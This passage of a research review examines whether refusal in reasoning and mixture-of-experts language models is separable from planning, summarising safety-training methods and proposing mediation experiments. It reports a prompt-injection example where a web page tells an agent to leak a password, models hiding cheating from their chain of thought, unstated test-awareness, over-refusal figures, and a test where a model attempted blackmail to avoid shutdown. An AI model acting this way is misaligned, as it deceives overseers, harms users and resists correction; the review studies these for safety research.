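| Yan and colleagues: four pairs after the same maths training | Dense models worsened more in three pairs, and in all four after subtracting the control | Total size, starting level of safety, and training received per expert |
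| Gao and colleagues: Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE model safer overall | Parameters used per token, and possibly training |
| Gao and colleagues: Qwen3-235B-A22B and smaller Qwen3 models | Large MoE model less safe than nearly all of them | Size, and for Qwen3-8B reinforcement learning against distillation |
| Gao and colleagues: DeepSeek-R1 and its distillations | MoE model safer | Size, distillation and safety training |
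| Yamaguchi and colleagues: GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek distillation | MoE model settled its outcome more gradually | Size, developer, reinforcement learning and deliberative alignment |
| Ri and colleagues: four reasoning models | Outcome equally readable at the first token in the MoE model | Size, developer and training |
| Ri and colleagues: each model before and after safety training | Large changes in refusal | Nothing, because architecture stayed fixed and only training changed |
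| Bosco and Srinivasan: attention, state-space, recurrent and hybrid models | Similar refusal direction, best read at different places | Developer and training data; no MoE or reasoning models |

Only one comparison changes training alone, and none changes architecture alone. The results therefore show that training has a large effect on refusal, but they do not rule out an effect of architecture. The most likely candidate for such an effect is the small but consistent disadvantage of dense models after maths training. Researchers could attribute it to the router only by comparing dense and MoE models that had the same training from the start.

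## Can a separate safety stage be built in on purpose?

Ordinary training doesn't seem to give models a strong safety check after their reasoning, but developers can try to add one. They can also train a model to make its safety decision before it reasons, or use separate weights for safety. We can judge each design by whether it lets developers change safety behaviour without changing planning.

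### A check between planning and acting

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) introduces MOSAIC, a method for building a safety check into agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling tools such as a file system or an email program. At every step, the model first writes a plan. It may then write a safety block covering the harm the planned action could do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether recent tool output looks suspicious. Finally, the model calls a tool, gives its answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the task and records a reason.

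No separate component decides whether to run the check. The check runs if the model writes the marker that opens a safety block, and the model learns when to do so through reinforcement learning. For each task, the model makes four attempts, and a judge model compares every pair:

alignment reward = number of wins + ½ × number of ties

Suppose a web page tells the agent to send out a user's password. In one attempt the agent refuses at once, in another it starts to obey and then stops, and in two it sends the password. If the judge prefers the attempts in that order and ties the last two, the rewards are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5. Scoring each attempt separately might miss the difference between the first two, since the agent doesn't send the password in either.

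total reward = alignment reward + format reward − length penalty

Well-formed output earns a format reward of up to 2. The length penalty is (L − 400)/400 for a step of L tokens, or zero if L is below 400. No part of the total reward is specifically for writing a safety block.

The researchers tested three trained models on AgentHarm, a collection of harmful tasks paired with harmless ones that differ only in intent.

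| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Steps with a safety block after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 72% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 30.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 0.1% |

We can combine the two kinds of mistake by adding the percentage of harmful tasks a model doesn't refuse and the percentage of harmless tasks it refuses. A perfect model scores 0, and one that refuses at random scores 100 however often it refuses. Training lowered this total from 39 to 28 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49 to 31 for Phi-4, but raised it from 27 to 34 for Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

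Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the only reasoning model of the three, wrote a safety block on about one step in 1,000. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to its rigid internal reasoning, but the length penalty may also have contributed. Before training, the model used 983 tokens per step on harmful tasks, which would reduce its reward by about 1.5 points when the largest possible alignment reward is 3. The training was meant to add a safety check, but it mostly shortened the model's plans, from 593 tokens to 187, and total tokens per step fell to 258.

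The check did matter in Qwen2.5-7B, which refused only 59% of the harmful tasks when the researchers trained it with a planning block and a refusal tool but no safety block. A written check after the plan can therefore make an ordinary chat model refuse more reliably. But the model uses the same weights to write the plan, the check and the refusal, and training updated all of those weights together. MOSAIC puts the safety check after the plan, but gives developers no way to adjust safety or planning without changing the other.

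The researchers also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same structure without training them. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from 0% to 92% for GPT-4o and 91% for GPT-5. The models probably started at 0% more because they lacked a refusal tool than because they were willing to do harm, since GPT-5's harm score without the structure was only 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the structure, GPT-5 also refused 24% of the harmless tasks.

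### A decision before planning

*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* places the safety decision before the chain of thought. It reports that three distilled DeepSeek models handled jailbreak prompts badly with their chain of thought switched on and much better with it off, and concludes that safety degrades only once the chain is enabled. "Only" is too strong as a general claim, because the Qwen3 models that Mao and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to more than 30% of prompts with thinking off. For the distilled models, though, the comparison suggests that they retain much of their ability to refuse and that reasoning interferes with it.

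The paper's method, PreSafe, trains the model to use that ability before it reasons:

1. A safer model, such as the same model with its reasoning off, responds to a set of requests. The researchers label each request by whether it refused.
2. They train a small text classifier to predict those labels. For any new request, it gives a target probability of refusal, t.
3. They feed the request to the reasoning model, average its last-layer activations over the prompt, and pass the average to a small added component called a linear head. The head gives its own probability, p.
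4. Training adjusts the head and the model together to bring p closer to t.

The loss for this last step is

loss = −[t · log p + (1 − t) · log(1 − p)]

If t is 0.9 and p is 0.2, the loss is about 1.47, and it falls to 0.33 when p reaches 0.9. The head is as simple as a probe, so it can improve much only if training changes the model's activations to separate requests to refuse from requests to answer. The researchers also fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason normally about harmless ones. They discard the head after training, so users run only the model.

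The table shows harmful-compliance rates for one of the six models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

| Training | StrongReject (plain harmful requests) | WildJailbreak (adversarial requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning without the head | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuning with the head | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Examples of immediate refusal alone stopped most compliance with plain requests but did little against disguised ones, where the head accounted for most of the improvement. Accuracy on mathematics and science tests stayed about the same. The weights changed most in the feed-forward networks of the deeper layers, while the attention weights changed little.

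The effect of training on over-refusal is less certain. On 500 harmless prompts, the six models refused between 4% and 17% before training and between 7% and 14% after it. The prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, so this was a much easier test than one using harmless requests that sound dangerous.

PreSafe protects refusal from planning by having the model make the safety decision first, so it refuses a blatant request for a phishing email before it has written any excuse for helping. But the added signal depends only on the prompt. If a user asks for "a friendly reminder to confirm your login details", the harm may become apparent only when the model works out what the message is for. PreSafe adds no check at that point, and the six models still complied with 14% to 25% of the WildJailbreak requests.

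### Prompting the model to reconsider

Other defences leave the decision in the chain of thought and try to improve it there. Ri and colleagues tested three that add text while the model reasons. SafePath puts a short safety phrase at the start, PSR interrupts the reasoning at intervals so the model can reflect on it, and SafeRemind inserts a reminder when the model seems about to decide. Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate, then the over-refusal rate.

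| Model | No defence | PSR | SafeRemind | SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% / 6.0% | 86.9% / 6.1% | 80.8% / 11.0% | 68.2% / 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% / 21.2% | 38.0% / 43.5% | 32.5% / 44.9% | 30.7% / 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% / 38.5% | 32.7% / 70.6% | 33.3% / 70.4% | 31.9% / 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% / 44.9% | 29.8% / 42.7% | 21.3% / 49.2% | 22.5% / 48.8% |

Harmful compliance fell and over-refusal rose in 10 of the 12 cases. In the other two, both with PSR, harmful compliance did not fall. Ri and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly make models more cautious.

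The results for the error total are more mixed. For Phi-4-Reasoning, it rose from 86 to about 104 with each defence, so the model refused harmless requests slightly more often than harmful ones. That is worse than refusing at random, though these prompts are deliberately hard. The total barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B. For Olmo-3-7B-Think, it fell from 92 to between 77 and 82, which looks like a real improvement.

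Even that gain may not mean a model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that answers everything scores 100 however well it can distinguish them, so making it more cautious can lower its total without improving that ability. Olmo-3-7B-Think and Qwen3-8B both started out answering most harmful requests, so they had the most room for this kind of gain.

The six training methods that Ri and colleagues tested were no more consistent. RAPO, which rewards a model for matching the amount of safety analysis to the risk of the request, lowered Qwen3-8B's error total from 93 to 70 but raised GPT-OSS-20B's from 71 to 112. R1-ACT, which trains on reasoning chains that include an explicit step for assessing harm, raised over-refusal in all four models and harmful compliance in three.

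The defences also did not make the reasoning look more deliberate. When Ri and colleagues repeated their count of switches in stance, PSR had reduced them in Phi-4-Reasoning from 0.66 per chain to 0.03. Switches that changed the answers also became rarer in most cases, although SafeRemind raised them in GPT-OSS-20B from 0.09 to 0.13 per chain. Methods that trained a model on its own reasoning reduced both the total and the switches that changed the answers, while those that used outside reasoning reduced the total but mostly preserved the switches that changed the answers.

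Over-refusal rose, so for most of these results it is hard to accept that the model switched less because it reached a well-founded view sooner, though that could explain some of them.

### Safety experts by design

All the designs so far keep safety and planning in the same weights. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe℃*, instead add new weights to a dense model. They train a probe on each layer to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones and choose the three layers whose probes work best. In each of these layers, they turn the feed-forward network into a small mixture of experts. The original network becomes the "general" expert, three copies of it become safety experts, and a new router is added.

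Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. The router can't choose the general expert, and only the safety experts and the router change. In the second stage the experts stay fixed, and the router learns from the same requests and 915 harmless ones:

router loss = −log(total probability of the safety experts) for a harmful request

router loss = −log(probability of the general expert) for a harmless request

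If the router gives the general expert a score of 0.4 and each safety expert 0.2, the loss is 0.51 for a harmful request and 0.92 for a harmless one. After training, developers can shift the router's scores with a setting called the safety temperature, which runs from 0 (favouring the general expert) to 1 (favouring the safety experts).

The table compares this design, at its middle setting, with fine-tuning the whole model on the same data. All three models are dense DeepSeek distillations.

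| Model | Version | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | Unaltered | 54.5% | 86.4% | 70.7% |
| | Fine-tuned | 86.3% | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| | UpSafe℃ | 89.8% | 74.4% | 75.3% |
| Llama-8B | Unaltered | 60.7% | 92.8% | 69.9% |
| | Fine-tuned | 85.4% | 80.4% | 71.4% |
| | UpSafe℃ | 86.5% | 82.8% | 75.7% |
| Qwen-14B | Unaltered | 63.2% | 93.2% | 85.8% |
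| | Fine-tuned | 89.0% | 86.0% | 81.3% |
| | UpSafe℃ | 91.8% | 86.4% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement in safety comes from the training data, since the new structure adds only one to four points over fine-tuning. The structure helps more clearly with coding, general knowledge and mathematics, where it scored four to eight points higher than the fine-tuned models. The safety scoring was also lenient, since a judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm and every answer below 5 counted as safe.

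UpSafe℃ builds in one kind of separation. It leaves the original weights unchanged, so developers can adjust or remove the safety experts without retraining the rest of the model. The safety temperature lets them do this while the model is running, and it gave a better balance between resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests than fine-tuning did.

But these weights are not separate from planning. The router chooses experts for every token, including those in the chain of thought, and the reasoning models learned from responses that contain safety reasoning. The safety experts therefore help generate both the plan for a harmful request and the refusal.

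It is also unclear what the router has learned to detect. Sun and colleagues show that it favours the safety experts on harmful requests and the general expert on MMLU questions, but the two sets of prompts differ in topic as well as in harm. Yan and colleagues' comparison of neurons has the same weakness.

### Experts built to be removed

UpSafe℃ adds experts to make a model safer. REX, the method in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026), adds experts to hold a model's dangerous knowledge, then deletes them. It is for developers who publish a model's weights, because anyone with the weights can remove an outside filter or train the model further.

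REX starts with an existing MoE model and adds eight experts to every MoE layer, copied from the experts that the router picks more often for hazardous text than for general text. Only the new experts learn during training on hazardous text, and only the original experts learn during training on general text, when the router can't use the new ones. Two more losses train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. The developers then delete the new experts and use a short round of training, called the cleanup here, to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

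The table shows accuracy for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, where guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU.

| Version | Hazardous biology | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 78.6% |
| Cleanup only, applied to the original | 41.6% | 81.8% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 77.2% |
| The same model with the new experts put back | 80.8% | 80.1% |

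The last two rows differ only in the new experts, which raise the score by 48 points, so those experts hold enough of the knowledge to restore the score almost completely. But deleting them without the cleanup left more than half of the model's above-chance score, because the original experts and attention still held much of the same knowledge. Heimersheim and Nanda warned that a component can be enough for an ability without being necessary for it, and this happened here even after training designed to gather the ability in one place.

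In another of the three models tested, deleting randomly chosen original experts left the score almost unchanged at 78.9%, while deleting the same number of new ones lowered it to 64.3%. So the effect isn't just damage from removing parts of the network.

The separation also survived further training fairly well. After the researchers fine-tuned the Qwen model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the score with REX rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%. With the best of nine existing methods for removing knowledge, it went from 44.1% back up to 78.3%. Developers have to fine-tune with the new experts attached and delete them afterwards, so that much of what the model relearns goes into the experts they remove. When the researchers deleted the experts first, the score reached 63.0%.

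REX removes knowledge, not refusal, and its main tests measure only what a model knows. A model without the hazardous biology knowledge might still try to answer a question about it and get it wrong. It could also still write a phishing email, which needs no hazardous knowledge. Refusal may be harder to gather into a few experts than biology, because a model has to refuse requests about many topics, while hazardous biology has its own vocabulary that the router can recognise. REX shows that training can put a good part of one ability into removable weights, so the same experiment is worth trying with refusal.

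### When training the answer changes the plan

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways that training pressure on a model's answers can also change its reasoning, a problem called feedback spillover. This is an obstacle for developers who might hope to create a separate safety stage more simply, by training only the answers and leaving the chain of thought alone.

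*Conditional spillover* occurs because the answer depends on the chain. A model's probability of producing a particular chain and answer is

P(chain, answer | prompt) = P(chain | prompt) × P(answer | prompt, chain)

Reinforcement learning usually raises the probability of the whole text that earned a reward, so both the planning and the answer change even if the judge reads only the answer.

Suppose a model writes two kinds of chain about the phishing request, equally often. The first discusses the fraud openly, and the judge rates 60% of its answers safe. The second never mentions fraud, and the judge rates 90% of its answers safe. The second kind outnumbers the first by 90 to 60 among the rewarded responses, so the model learns to write more of it. This is harmless if those chains contain a better plan. It is a problem if they lead to the same fraud in wording that the judge doesn't recognise,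 because the developers also lose the warning sign of a chain that mentions fraud.

*Parametric spillover* occurs because the same weights produce both stages. If training makes a model avoid certain words or topics in its answers, the model may avoid them in its reasoning too, even if the reward never depended directly on the chain of thought. In the roadmap's example, a model gets a penalty for mentioning in its answer that it cheated. The penalty can stop the model from discussing cheating in its chain of thought while it goes on cheating. It remains unclear whether this pressure could also push a model into reasoning in a hidden code.

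Spillover makes it harder to interpret a model whose developers say they trained only its answers for safety. OpenAI, for example, did not train the gpt-oss chain of thought to meet the safety standards of the final answer, but training on the answers may have shaped the chain anyway. If such a model reasons cautiously and then refuses, we can't tell from the training method alone whether the caution came first or training on refusals produced it.

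### Two models instead of one

Developers could limit spillover by using one model to write the chain of thought and another to write the answer. They could reward the planner for solving problems and the answerer for being both helpful and safe. Parametric spillover would disappear because the two models would share no weights during training. Conditional spillover would disappear only if the safety reward never reached the planner. Otherwise, the planner would learn to write chains of thought that tend to produce safe answers.

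When a single model plans and then answers, attention can draw on the activations it computed while planning, including information it never put into words. A separate answerer would receive only the planner's text and compute its own activations from it. A plan missing from the text therefore couldn't affect the answer, unless the text carried it in some coded form.

The refusal would still depend on the plan, which is necessary for catching harm that the prompt doesn't reveal. If the plan includes "the user probably trains bank staff", the answerer might accept that excuse as readily as the planner did, especially if both began as copies of the same model. But developers could train the answerer on thousands of such excuses until it rejected them, without changing the planner's weights.

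## Which experiments would settle the question?

An experiment can decide between the three accounts only if they predict different results. Ordinary conversations rarely help, because the prompt, the plan and the answer usually match. Researchers have to create a mismatch by changing one and holding the others fixed.

Pairs of nearly identical prompts are useful for these experiments. For example, one prompt might ask for an email that "tricks customers into sharing passwords", while the harmless version asks for one that "stops customers from sharing passwords". Both prompts have the same topic and number of words, so researchers can copy activations from one to the other word by word, and a difference in the answers probably comes from whether the request is harmful.

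### What each account predicts

The table covers three interventions on a harmful prompt that a model normally refuses. A run is one full pass from prompt to answer.

| Intervention | Prompt account | Reasoning account | Late-check account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the reasoning text with a plan to help | Refusal stays | Refusal disappears | Refusal stays, because the check catches the plan |
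| Keep the text and patch the boundary activations from a run that ended in help | Refusal mostly stays, because the answer can still draw on the prompt | Refusal mostly stays, because the answer can still draw on the reasoning | Refusal disappears if the plan was to help, and stays if the plan was to refuse |
| Keep the text and patch the prompt's activations from the harmless twin | Refusal disappears | Refusal stays | Refusal stays if the check judges the plan, and may disappear if it judges the prompt |

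None of these interventions identifies a late check by itself. The prompt account and the late-check account both predict that refusals survive a new plan. Patching the boundary should distinguish the two accounts, but a model might decide to refuse while reading the prompt, then copy that decision to the boundary tokens and use it from there when answering. The patch would then remove the refusal even though the model decided nothing at the boundary.

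The best evidence would come from a model that refuses after planning to help, still refuses when researchers patch the prompt's activations, and stops refusing when they patch the boundary. This would point to a check that takes the plan as input.

A check that judges the prompt again is harder to tell from an early decision, because both depend on the prompt. Since recognising harm is separable from refusing, researchers could remove only the refusal signal from the prompt's activations and leave the recognition of harm in place. If the model still refuses, it probably made that decision later, based on the recognition.

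### How much of the effect runs through the text?

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. Here the cause is the harm in the prompt, the intermediate step is the reasoning text, and the outcome is refusal. The researchers would combine each prompt with each chain of thought and sample many answers. These figures are invented:

| | Reasoning written for the harmful prompt | Reasoning written for the harmless prompt |
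|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | 90% refused | 30% refused |
| Harmless prompt | 65% refused | 5% refused |

The total effect is the difference between the two natural combinations. The indirect effect is the part that runs through the text, and the direct effect is the part that runs around it:

total effect = 90 − 5 = 85 points

indirect effect = 90 − 30 = 60 points

direct effect = 30 − 5 = 25 points

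Starting from the harmless prompt gives the same split. Adding the harmful prompt's reasoning raises the refusal rate from 5% to 65%, again 60 points, and switching to the harmful prompt as well adds the remaining 25 points.

The two calculations can disagree. If the model refused only 40% of the time when given the harmless prompt with the harmful prompt's reasoning, the text would account for 60 points by one calculation and 35 by the other. The 25-point gap would mean the text has more influence when the prompt is also harmful. Researchers should therefore test all four cells, not just the three the formulas use.

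The model would refuse a harmful prompt paired with harmless reasoning about 90% of the time if the prompt account were completely right, and about 5% of the time if the reasoning account were. The invented figure of 30% falls between these. The prompt and the reasoning might both contribute to every refusal, or the reasoning might decide the outcome for about 70% of prompts and the prompt itself for the rest. We would need results for individual prompts to distinguish these possibilities.

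The 25 points that don't pass through the text might still come from planning. When a model reads a chain of thought that researchers have pasted in, it computes new activations for every token. These depend on the prompt as well as the text, so they could contain a hidden plan. To test this, researchers would also patch the activations at the reasoning tokens and measure how many of the 25 points this accounts for.

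*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, has already applied this logic inside a model. It studies the J-space, a small part of the activations that holds words the model is disposed to say. The researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such as working out which country a clue refers to. They then swapped the model's representation of that step for another.

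Swapping only the part inside the J-space changed the answer to match in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for swapping only the part outside it. Repeating the outside swap while holding the J-space at its original values reduced the figure to 6%, so about 22 of the 28 points came from the outside swap's effect on the J-space. The same procedure would show whether a refusal runs through the boundary activations.

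### Prompts and reasoning that don't belong together

Two of the four cells pair a request with reasoning that a model would almost never produce for it. In one, a request to protect customers comes before a chain of thought about a user who wants to trick them. The model might refuse because it judged the request harmful, or because the text makes no sense. In the other, the model might follow the pasted reasoning and write the protective email, which is neither a refusal nor harmful compliance. The 65% and the 30% could therefore partly measure confusion.

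Resampling avoids much of this problem. Researchers sample many chains of thought from one prompt, sort them by whether the plan is to help or refuse, and sample several answers from each. The model generates every chain itself in response to that prompt, and chance alone determines which chain it generates. The comparison therefore works like a randomised trial, and a difference in the answers must come from the chains. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared five chains per prompt this way, although they did not sort the chains by plan.

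This works only for prompts that lead to both kinds of plan, so it can't be used on a blatant request that the model always plans to refuse. Researchers could instead replace one sentence and let the model write the rest, so that it can correct a sentence that doesn't fit. The model may seldom do so. Hu and colleagues cite work which found that models' reflection on their own reasoning mostly confirms what they have already written and rarely changes the answer.

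Resampling from one prompt also can't measure the direct effect, because the prompt never changes. In principle, researchers can estimate the missing cells from natural chains by giving each one a weight:

w = P(chain | harmless prompt) / P(chain | harmful prompt)

A reasoning chain that the model wrote for the harmful prompt gets a weight near 1 if the model could equally well have written it for the harmless prompt, and near 0 if it only makes sense for the harmful one. The weighted refusal rate then estimates how often the model would refuse the harmful prompt after the kind of reasoning it writes for the harmless one, without inserting text it didn't write for that prompt.

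This method fails for long chains. If each token is only 2% less likely after the harmless prompt, a chain of 500 tokens has a weight of 0.98^500, or about 1 in 24,000. A few unusual chains would then determine the estimate. The method suits very similar prompts and short reasoning. In other cases, researchers will have to use mismatched pairs, with a separate category for answers that don't fit the request.

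### A double dissociation

Mediation analysis shows which path through the model produces a refusal. To show that safety behaviour and planning are independent, researchers need one intervention that removes refusal but leaves planning intact, and another that damages planning but leaves refusal intact. Psychologists call this pair of results a double dissociation.

Showing only that planning can be impaired without affecting refusal, or only the reverse, could mislead. Suppose both use the same mechanism, but a maths problem takes 30 correct steps and a refusal takes one. Slight damage to the mechanism would then ruin the maths and barely affect refusal, as if the two were separate. No single level of damage to a shared mechanism could also ruin refusal while barely affecting the maths.

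The table shows what success might look like, again with invented figures.

| Intervention | Blatant harmful requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Long maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 70% | 8% | 60% |
| Late check disabled | 40% | 30% | 5% | 59% |
| Planning disrupted | 94% | 35% | 9% | 20% |
| Random change of equal size | 95% | 69% | 8% | 58% |

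Disrupting planning halves refusals of disguised requests, but this isn't evidence against a separate safety check, since the check may need the plan to detect disguised harm. Blatant requests are the fairer test of whether the check can run without the planning mechanism.

The J-space experiments come close to half of this design. The researchers removed the strongest J-space contents at each token and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. Removing the J-space contents reduced accuracy on multi-step questions from nearly perfect to near zero at the highest strength, but hardly changed the model's scores on tests of multiple-choice knowledge, sentiment judgment and answer extraction from a passage. A similar intervention could be the one that disrupts planning, if it didn't change the model's refusals.

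Removing everything strong from the J-space could remove recognition of harm as well as planning. Researchers gave a trained chat model a message from a user who had taken either a normal or a dangerous dose of a painkiller. While the model was still reading the message, the J-space contained words such as "safe" for the normal dose and "dangerous" for the overdose. An experiment would therefore need to remove the two kinds of content separately.

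The intervention also affected maths performance much less when the model wrote out its working. The researchers think writing down the steps reduces the need to hold them internally. A standard reasoning test that allows a long chain of thought could therefore miss damage to hidden planning. The maths column should include results for the same problems answered with and without written reasoning.

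Several controls are necessary:

- *Random changes of equal size.* The J-space researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads that best passed J-space contents between tokens, and compared them with equal numbers of random heads from the same layers. Disabling the chosen heads cut the rate at which the model reported a planted thought from 54% to 9%, while disabling the random ones didn't reduce it. Yin and colleagues' removal of refusal suppression heads lacked this comparison.
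- *Reasoning benchmarks with long solutions.* Short-answer tests such as MMLU can miss the damage.
- *Over-refusal.* The harmless requests should include some that sound dangerous, or a model that has become more cautious about everything will look safer.
- *Coherent answers.* Judges need a category for responses that neither refuse nor help. Marbut and colleagues used one, and six human raters agreed with their automated judge on 85% of the labels for harmful compliance in 750 responses.
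- *Held-out prompts.* Researchers should test on topics and phrasings that they didn't use to find the component, since otherwise it may only detect those topics.

The experiments should also vary the strength and timing of each intervention. Hu and colleagues describe work in which interventions on a model's reasoning behaviour were most effective after the model had finished setting out the problem, and interventions that were too strong returned the model to its original behaviour. If an intervention fails to change refusal at one strength and one moment, that is therefore weak evidence that refusal is independent.

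Researchers could also train only a model's answers and check whether its planning changes. In a related experiment in the J-space paper, researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only on the reflections, which drew on ethical principles. Its behaviour improved on uninterrupted tasks, and removing the new principles from its J-space largely reversed the improvement. If training on answers works the same way, feedback spillover will often affect the hidden plan too.

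### A fair comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models

No comparison of dense and MoE models so far has changed only the architecture. A fair one would train at least three models from scratch: an MoE model, a dense model with as many parameters as the MoE model uses per token, and a dense model with as many parameters as the MoE model has in total. Comparing the MoE model with only one dense model would confuse the effect of the router with the effect of size.

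All three models would learn from the same text in the same order, then receive the same reasoning training and the same safety training. Keeping the training identical is easy with imitation, since every model can copy the same written chains, but harder with reinforcement learning, where each model trains on its own outputs and these differ from the first step. Researchers could run both versions and use the imitation version as the strict comparison. They would also need to repeat each run from several random starting points, because two models trained the same way can still end up different.

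The size of the test matters as much as how well the models are matched. After maths training, three of the four gaps Yan and colleagues found between dense and MoE models were about one percentage point, measured on 300 prompts. By the usual statistical standard, researchers would need nearly 15,000 prompts per model to distinguish a harmful-compliance rate of 10% from one of 11%, and about 700 to distinguish 10% from 15%. Using the same prompts for every model would reduce these numbers, because some prompts are harder than others for all models.

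Researchers would compare how far safety behaviour separates from planning in each model, not how often each model refuses. They would run the double dissociation on all three models and see whether the MoE model loses less reasoning ability than the other two when the check is disabled, or whether its refusals fall less when its planning is disrupted. The models should start with similar refusal rates and maths scores, since a model that refuses nearly everything has little room to change.

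If the models differ, separate patches at the boundary tokens could show why. Copying a layer's whole output would mix attention, routing and the experts' calculations. Researchers could instead take two runs on the same topic, one that ended in refusal and one that ended in help, and copy one part at a time from the refusing run into the helping run:

1. *Attention.* Copy only what attention added, then let the router and the experts respond to it.
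2. *Routing.* Impose the refusing run's choice of experts and weights, but let those experts work on the helping run's vector.
3. *Expert calculations.* Keep the helping run's choice of experts, but give them the refusing run's vector.

If the routing patch alone restored most refusals, the MoE model would have a separate route for refusing. If the attention patch did so in both the dense and the MoE models, refusal would mostly depend on information that attention brings from earlier tokens, and the router would matter little. The expert patch has a direct counterpart in a dense model, where researchers can give the single feed-forward network the other run's vector, but the routing patch does not. Any refusals the routing patch restores therefore directly measure what the router adds.

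Comparing two runs at the same boundary tokens also cancels out routing changes caused only by the switch to answering. Researchers should patch in the opposite direction too, because a part that can restore refusal may not be necessary for it.

The Qwen3 family offers the closest match among existing models. Researchers could compare the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-32B, which has a similar total number of parameters, and with Qwen3-4B, which uses a similar number per token, but the three may have been trained differently. The OLMo, Phi and Mistral pairs that Yan and colleagues matched don't have a reasoning mode, although researchers could teach both models in a pair to reason by training them on the same written chains of thought.

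An experiment that needs less compute would start from one dense reasoning model. Researchers would copy its feed-forward networks to make the experts of an MoE model, much as Sun and colleagues did in three layers to add safety experts. They would then continue training the original and the converted model on the same data. Comparing the two would show whether experts make refusal and planning become more separate during further training. It wouldn't show what an MoE model learns from the beginning, since the converted model would inherit the dense model's way of refusing.

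### Plans that the model doesn't write down

All of these experiments depend on knowing what the model planned, and the written chain of thought is an incomplete record of that. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative as models improve, a conflict between the written plan and the answer will be weaker evidence of a late check, because the model may have planned to refuse all along.

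It is especially easy for a model to decide whether to refuse without writing out its reasoning, because the choice requires far fewer intermediate results than a long calculation. The maths experiment with the J-space suggests that a long calculation is hard to complete without writing those results down.

Models sometimes hold views they don't write down. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In seven of 16 evaluations, the model never wrote this suspicion down, but signs of it appeared in its activations in more than 5% of transcripts. In real coding sessions, where it was not being tested, the rate was 4%.

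Researchers have several tools for finding such hidden content, the simplest of which starts from the written text. *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka, 2025) describes a dataset of about 52,000 sentences that four dense reasoning models wrote in response to harmful prompts. A language model labelled each sentence with up to three of 20 behaviours, such as stating a legal concern or intending to refuse. The researchers then computed a direction for each behaviour by taking the difference between the models' mean activations on sentences with that label and on those without it.

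These labels could help researchers sort chains by plan, but the models very rarely stated a plan to comply. Only 168 sentences were labeled as intending to comply with a harmful request, while 7,221 gave details of a harmful method and 5,304 expressed an intention to refuse or respond safely. The models usually started helping without saying they would. A search for refusals that follow an explicit decision to comply would therefore miss most of the relevant cases, so researchers should count starting to work out the harmful answer as a plan to help.

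The directions may not detect hidden plans either. Chacón Menke and colleagues assume that a behaviour looks the same in the activations whether or not the model writes it down, and they leave testing this to future work. The direction for flagging a prompt as harmful was also active in the first tokens of the reasoning on harmless prompts. The researchers suggest that this reflects an initial screening, but such activity would cause false alarms in a search for early decisions.

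The J-space offers a way to read activations without labelled examples. To find it, the researchers measured how a small change in an activation h in one layer affects the final layer's vector at the same token and at later ones, and averaged this over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for each word, and norm rescales the vector. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. Averaging over many texts removes effects specific to one context.

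When Sonnet 4.5 read a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the list included "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activations changed the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a plain-language introduction to the work, compares the J-space to the thoughts people can describe and use deliberately, as opposed to the much larger amount of processing they can't.

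The contents of the J-space can also affect safety behaviour. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When the researchers removed words related to tests and fiction from the J-space, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The model had behaved well partly because it recognised the situation as artificial, although in most runs it still refused on ethical grounds.

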